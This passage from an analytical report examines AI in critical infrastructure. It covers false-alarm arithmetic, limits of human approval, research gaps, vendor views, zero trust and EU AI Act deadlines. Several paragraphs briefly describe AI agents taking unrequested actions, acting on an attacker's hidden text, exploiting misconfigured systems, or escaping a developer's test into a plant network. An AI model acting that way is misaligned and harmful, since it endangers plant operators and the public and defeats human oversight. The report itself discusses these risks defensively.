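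They also ask that false alarms be "rare" but don't give a number. Suppose the AI assesses each of the 20 generators once a month, or 240 times a year in total. Four generators would fail during the year, and the AI catches three of those failures in time. If it raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 236 assessments, the company gets about 12 false alarms and three correct alarms. At 1 per cent, the company gets two or three false alarms.

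False alarms could be called rare at either rate, but only the lower rate meets the target for downtime. Without AI, four failures at 10 days each cause 40 days of downtime. With AI, the missed failure still causes 10 days, three planned repairs take 4 days each, and every false alarm takes a generator out of service for a day. The total is 34 days at the 5 per cent rate, a reduction of 15 per cent, and about 24 days at the 1 per cent rate, a reduction of 39 per cent.

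The threshold for going back is hard to set too. At the 5 per cent rate, only one alarm in five is real even when the AI works as expected. Four false alarms in a row would then happen about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), so a company that gave up after four would often abandon a working system. A run of 15 false alarms, about a year's worth, would happen less than 4 per cent of the time. The company therefore needs most of a year to judge the AI from its alarms alone, and should keep the old service dates for the most important pumps until then.

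### Where the advice runs out

Human approval works for generators but not for every system. Google's cooling system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. An operator who took two minutes to check each one would spend 9.6 hours a day checking. The operator would start approving decisions without looking, especially after months of good advice. A plant can check for this by recording how long each approval takes and how often operators refuse.

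The agencies ask owners to limit AI control without a person in the loop, but they don't ban it, and they accept thresholds as the points where a person steps in. Their guidance can be read as allowing a better arrangement, in which the AI acts alone inside a tested range and an operator decides whether it may go outside that range. The controllers at Google and ENEOS Materials work roughly this way. This arrangement depends on engineers choosing the range well, and the agencies give little help with that.

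The lack of error rates is easier to defend, because the principles cover dams, factories and traffic systems, and no single figure would suit all of them. The agencies could still have told owners to write down their own maximum rates of false alarms and missed faults before buying. Their generator example has figures for the expected benefits and a ceiling on network use, at 80 per cent of bandwidth, but no figures for mistakes.

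The agencies concede that current international AI standards are mostly written for IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards plants require. The three standards documents they recommend are all about security, so none would help an engineer prove that an AI can't cause a physical accident such as a flood.

The guidance is voluntary. Its acknowledgements name six companies that helped with it: BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks. All but BP sell network or security products, and none develops frontier AI. Their involvement doesn't make the advice on monitoring wrong, but it may help explain why the agencies say more about network connections than about testing a model's judgement.

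### What research on AI security leaves out

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) is a review for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, of research on frontier AI and the security of critical infrastructure. The team searched for work published between January 2015 and January 2026, screened 250 records and kept 226. They sorted the evidence using 50 questions, ten on each of five topics: new abilities for attackers and defenders, ways into a system, failures that spread between systems, who is in control, and how well organisations respond.

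Their main finding is that researchers often assume conditions that plants don't have.

| What researchers often assume | What plants usually have |
| --- | --- |
| Experiments they can repeat offline | Continuous operation and few chances to test |
| Models and data they can inspect | A supplier's model they can't look into |
| One system with clear boundaries | Connections to other companies and sectors |
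| A person who oversees the AI | An operator who needs the time and authority to overrule it |
| Skilled staff and finished tools | Staff who have to learn while the plant runs |

The distillation experiment described earlier is an example, because the researchers paused the simulated plant while the language models worked out what to do.

Thapa and colleagues also complain that principles such as "human oversight" seldom become procedures that specify what an operator should record, whom to call or how to isolate a model while the plant keeps running. The same criticism applies to much of the nine agencies' advice.

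In their review, Thapa and colleagues propose an easy-to-use measure, the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it, whereas researchers usually measure how accurately a detector spots a problem. In the earlier water tank example, the level took 15 minutes to rise from the alarm at 3.2 metres to the safety sensor at 3.5. If software spots the model's bad advice within a minute, and an engineer then takes 5 minutes to confirm the warning, 4 to find out who may overrule the model and 10 to get approval, the response takes 20 minutes, 5 more than the water took to reach the sensor. Letting the operator on shift overrule the model would save up to 14 of those minutes, while better detection could save at most one.

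Only 23 of the review's sources deal with failures that spread from one system to another, compared with 157 on new abilities for attackers and defenders. The reviewers call the evidence on spreading failures sparse and say their counts show what people have studied, not how often things go wrong. They give a hypothetical example in which an attacker tampers with the documents used by a grid company's AI assistant, and the resulting mistake puts stress on neighbouring systems. Many plants sharing one model could plausibly fail together, and the arithmetic of common-cause failures supports this, but nobody has yet documented how large the effect would be.

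The review also leaves out safety failures that don't involve security, so it offers little on ordinary mistakes. The reviewers acknowledge that sorting sources under 50 questions takes judgement.

### Robert Lee: monitoring before adoption

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), the head of Dragos, argues that owners are connecting AI to plants when they can't see what is happening inside them. Lee says boards and investors are pushing for AI, which puts pressure on testing and reduces scrutiny of new suppliers.

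He worries that the AI market could crash and a supplier could suddenly disappear. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), he tells owners to ask what would happen to their software and data if the supplier went bankrupt or another company bought it. He also worries that something could go wrong and nobody could work out why, because the plant kept no usable records and the AI had made the process more complicated.

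The second worry has good support, because missing logs almost prevented investigators from reconstructing the attack on the smaller Polish heating plant.

Lee's figures are less convincing. Dragos found that companies with comprehensive monitoring of their OT contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 across the industry. Companies that pay for thorough monitoring probably also have more staff, better backups and more practice, so monitoring may explain only part of the difference. Ransomware is also a different problem from a faulty model. Dragos sells monitoring and names its own product in the longer article.

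Still, his order of work makes sense for AI that will control something. Without a record of normal operation, operators can't tell whether the AI has improved the plant. But a tool that only searches manuals is useful and fairly harmless, and waiting for a full monitoring system would delay its purchase.

### TrustedSec: one policy for the whole company

In *We've Seen This Movie*, Brockway (2026), of the security consultancy TrustedSec, objects to IT and OT each writing their own rules for AI. He argues that the two grew apart without anyone choosing it, which has left companies with incomplete equipment lists and muddled responses to incidents, and that separate AI rules will cause the same thing to happen again.

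His example is a maintenance team with a stamping press that only one veteran, who will soon retire, knows how to restart. The team loads the manuals and fault history into a small model on a device beside the PLC. Downtime falls, but the company's security staff don't know that the model exists or what it may recommend.

The nine agencies want IT and OT specialists to govern AI together. Brockway doesn't blame the agencies, but he fears that plant staff will treat the advice to fit AI into existing processes as permission to run a separate programme. He wants one company-wide policy on which AI is allowed, what data it may use and who is responsible for mistakes, with each plant deciding how to carry it out.

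A company can bring together the people who make the rules, as Brockway wants, and still separate its networks with a one-way gateway, as the agencies want. The harder disputes are over the rules themselves. If the policy requires every AI system to take security updates within 30 days, a plant that shuts down once a year can't comply, however much freedom it has over the details. The policy would need different deadlines for plants, and plant engineers would have to take part in writing it, with enough authority to insist on those deadlines.

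Brockway offers no evidence that companies with a single policy have fewer accidents, and says that research on the subject barely exists. TrustedSec sells advice on bringing the two sides together.

### The OT Cyber Coalition: AI as a defence

The OT Cyber Coalition published its report on 17 November 2026, after four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration fall into three groups: better basic security, more use of AI defences in OT, and more resilience during disruptions. Few organisations in its survey could keep up manual operation, which is an argument for the third group.

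The second group is more contentious, because an AI defence that acts by itself also has power over the plant. The case for such defences got stronger within two weeks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, reported numerous US incidents in which attackers had used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion, including some at critical infrastructure organisations. According to CISA, these tools make attacks faster and more numerous but exploit the same weaknesses as before, so its first recommendations are to take equipment off the internet, install patches and use stronger logins.

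*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA is also urging "advance authorization" to speed up containment. For example, a manager at a waterworks could sign an order that lets security software cut the link between the office and the plant at any hour. The manager would still make the decision, but before an attack instead of during it.

Seventy participants are enough to gather ideas from, but roundtables can't show whether AI defences work in plants. Companies that sell such defences would also gain if Congress followed the advice.

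### US guidance in 2026: zero trust and AI incidents

Zero trust is an approach to security in which nobody gets access merely for being inside the network. Every user and device must prove its identity, and the owner plans as if an intruder had already got in. IT departments have used it for years. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, published on 29 April 2026 by five US agencies and departments (CISA, DoW, DOE, FBI and DOS), explains how to adapt it to plants. The agencies and departments call blanket use of the IT version "neither reasonable nor feasible", partly because scanning some old devices for weaknesses could interrupt a plant's industrial process.

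The approach fits AI agents well. An agent inside the control network would get its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, and the plant would keep checking both. Old PLCs are again the difficulty, because they can't check who sent a command. The owner has to put a newer device in front of them or wait until they are replaced. The five agencies recommend using procurement to remove such constraints, which may take a plant a decade or more.

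A second document deals with AI that does something nobody asked for. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from limiting an agent's access to notifying the government. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents and say it may also apply to those that use them. The NSA's announcement, however, encourages all organisations that use such AI to adopt the practices (NSA (2026)).

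Several of the practices recommended for developers would be familiar in a refinery, including recording near-misses, running drills, and checking that containment works before restarting an agent. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit badly configured systems often, so a plant that still has default passwords should expect this from any agent it lets onto its network.

The definition of an incident suits a plant less well. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed, including unauthorised movement of physical equipment. But if an attacker's hidden text made the agent act, the agencies count the action as instructed and treat it as a different kind of incident. An operator who sees a valve close for no apparent reason can't know which kind has happened, so the plant needs one response for both. Investigators can classify the event afterwards.

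Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document's practices leave victims dangerously exposed. A plant that uses no AI could be such a victim if an agent escaped from a developer's test and reached the plant's network. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, but nothing obliges developers to do so. Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* matches the practices to equipment inventories and anomaly detection, which Nozomi sells.

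### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act is binding, and it treats AI as high-risk if the supplier intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. Suppliers of these systems have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in event logs and let a person oversee and stop the system. They also have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act sets no maximum error rate, but a water company could at least compare the stated accuracy of two products, which the nine agencies' principles don't guarantee.

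These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes as keeping the law's main provisions. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the current dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include infrastructure;
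- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Suppliers who follow these standards can presume that they comply with the law, so without them each supplier has to work out for itself what would satisfy the law.

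Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU has only postponed the problem. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendments mostly cosmetic. For plants, the delay is reasonable if the standards arrive and give useful guidance on physical processes. If they are as centred on IT as the existing ones, plant owners will face the same uncertainty in December 2027, with legal penalties added.

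The Act's scope is also uncertain. Its definition of a safety component includes anything whose failure endangers people's health, which seems to cover an AI that sets the chlorine dose. But an explanatory note in the 2024 text describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect it and are not needed for it to function. A waterworks can't function without chlorine dosing, so a supplier could argue that the AI falls outside the definition. Refineries and chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list, although the rules for products may cover some of their equipment.

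A waterworks that gives a general-purpose language model a high-risk role takes on the supplier's duties. It would then have to document and test a model that it didn't build and can't inspect. That is a strong reason to keep such a model in an advisory role or to buy a finished product from someone who accepts the duties.

The 2024 text also exempts most systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. If the same exemption applies from the new date, a controller with built-in AI that reaches the market in November 2027 could run for 15 years without having to meet the high-risk requirements. An owner who wants the Act's documentation and accuracy figures before the rules take effect must ask for them in the contract.
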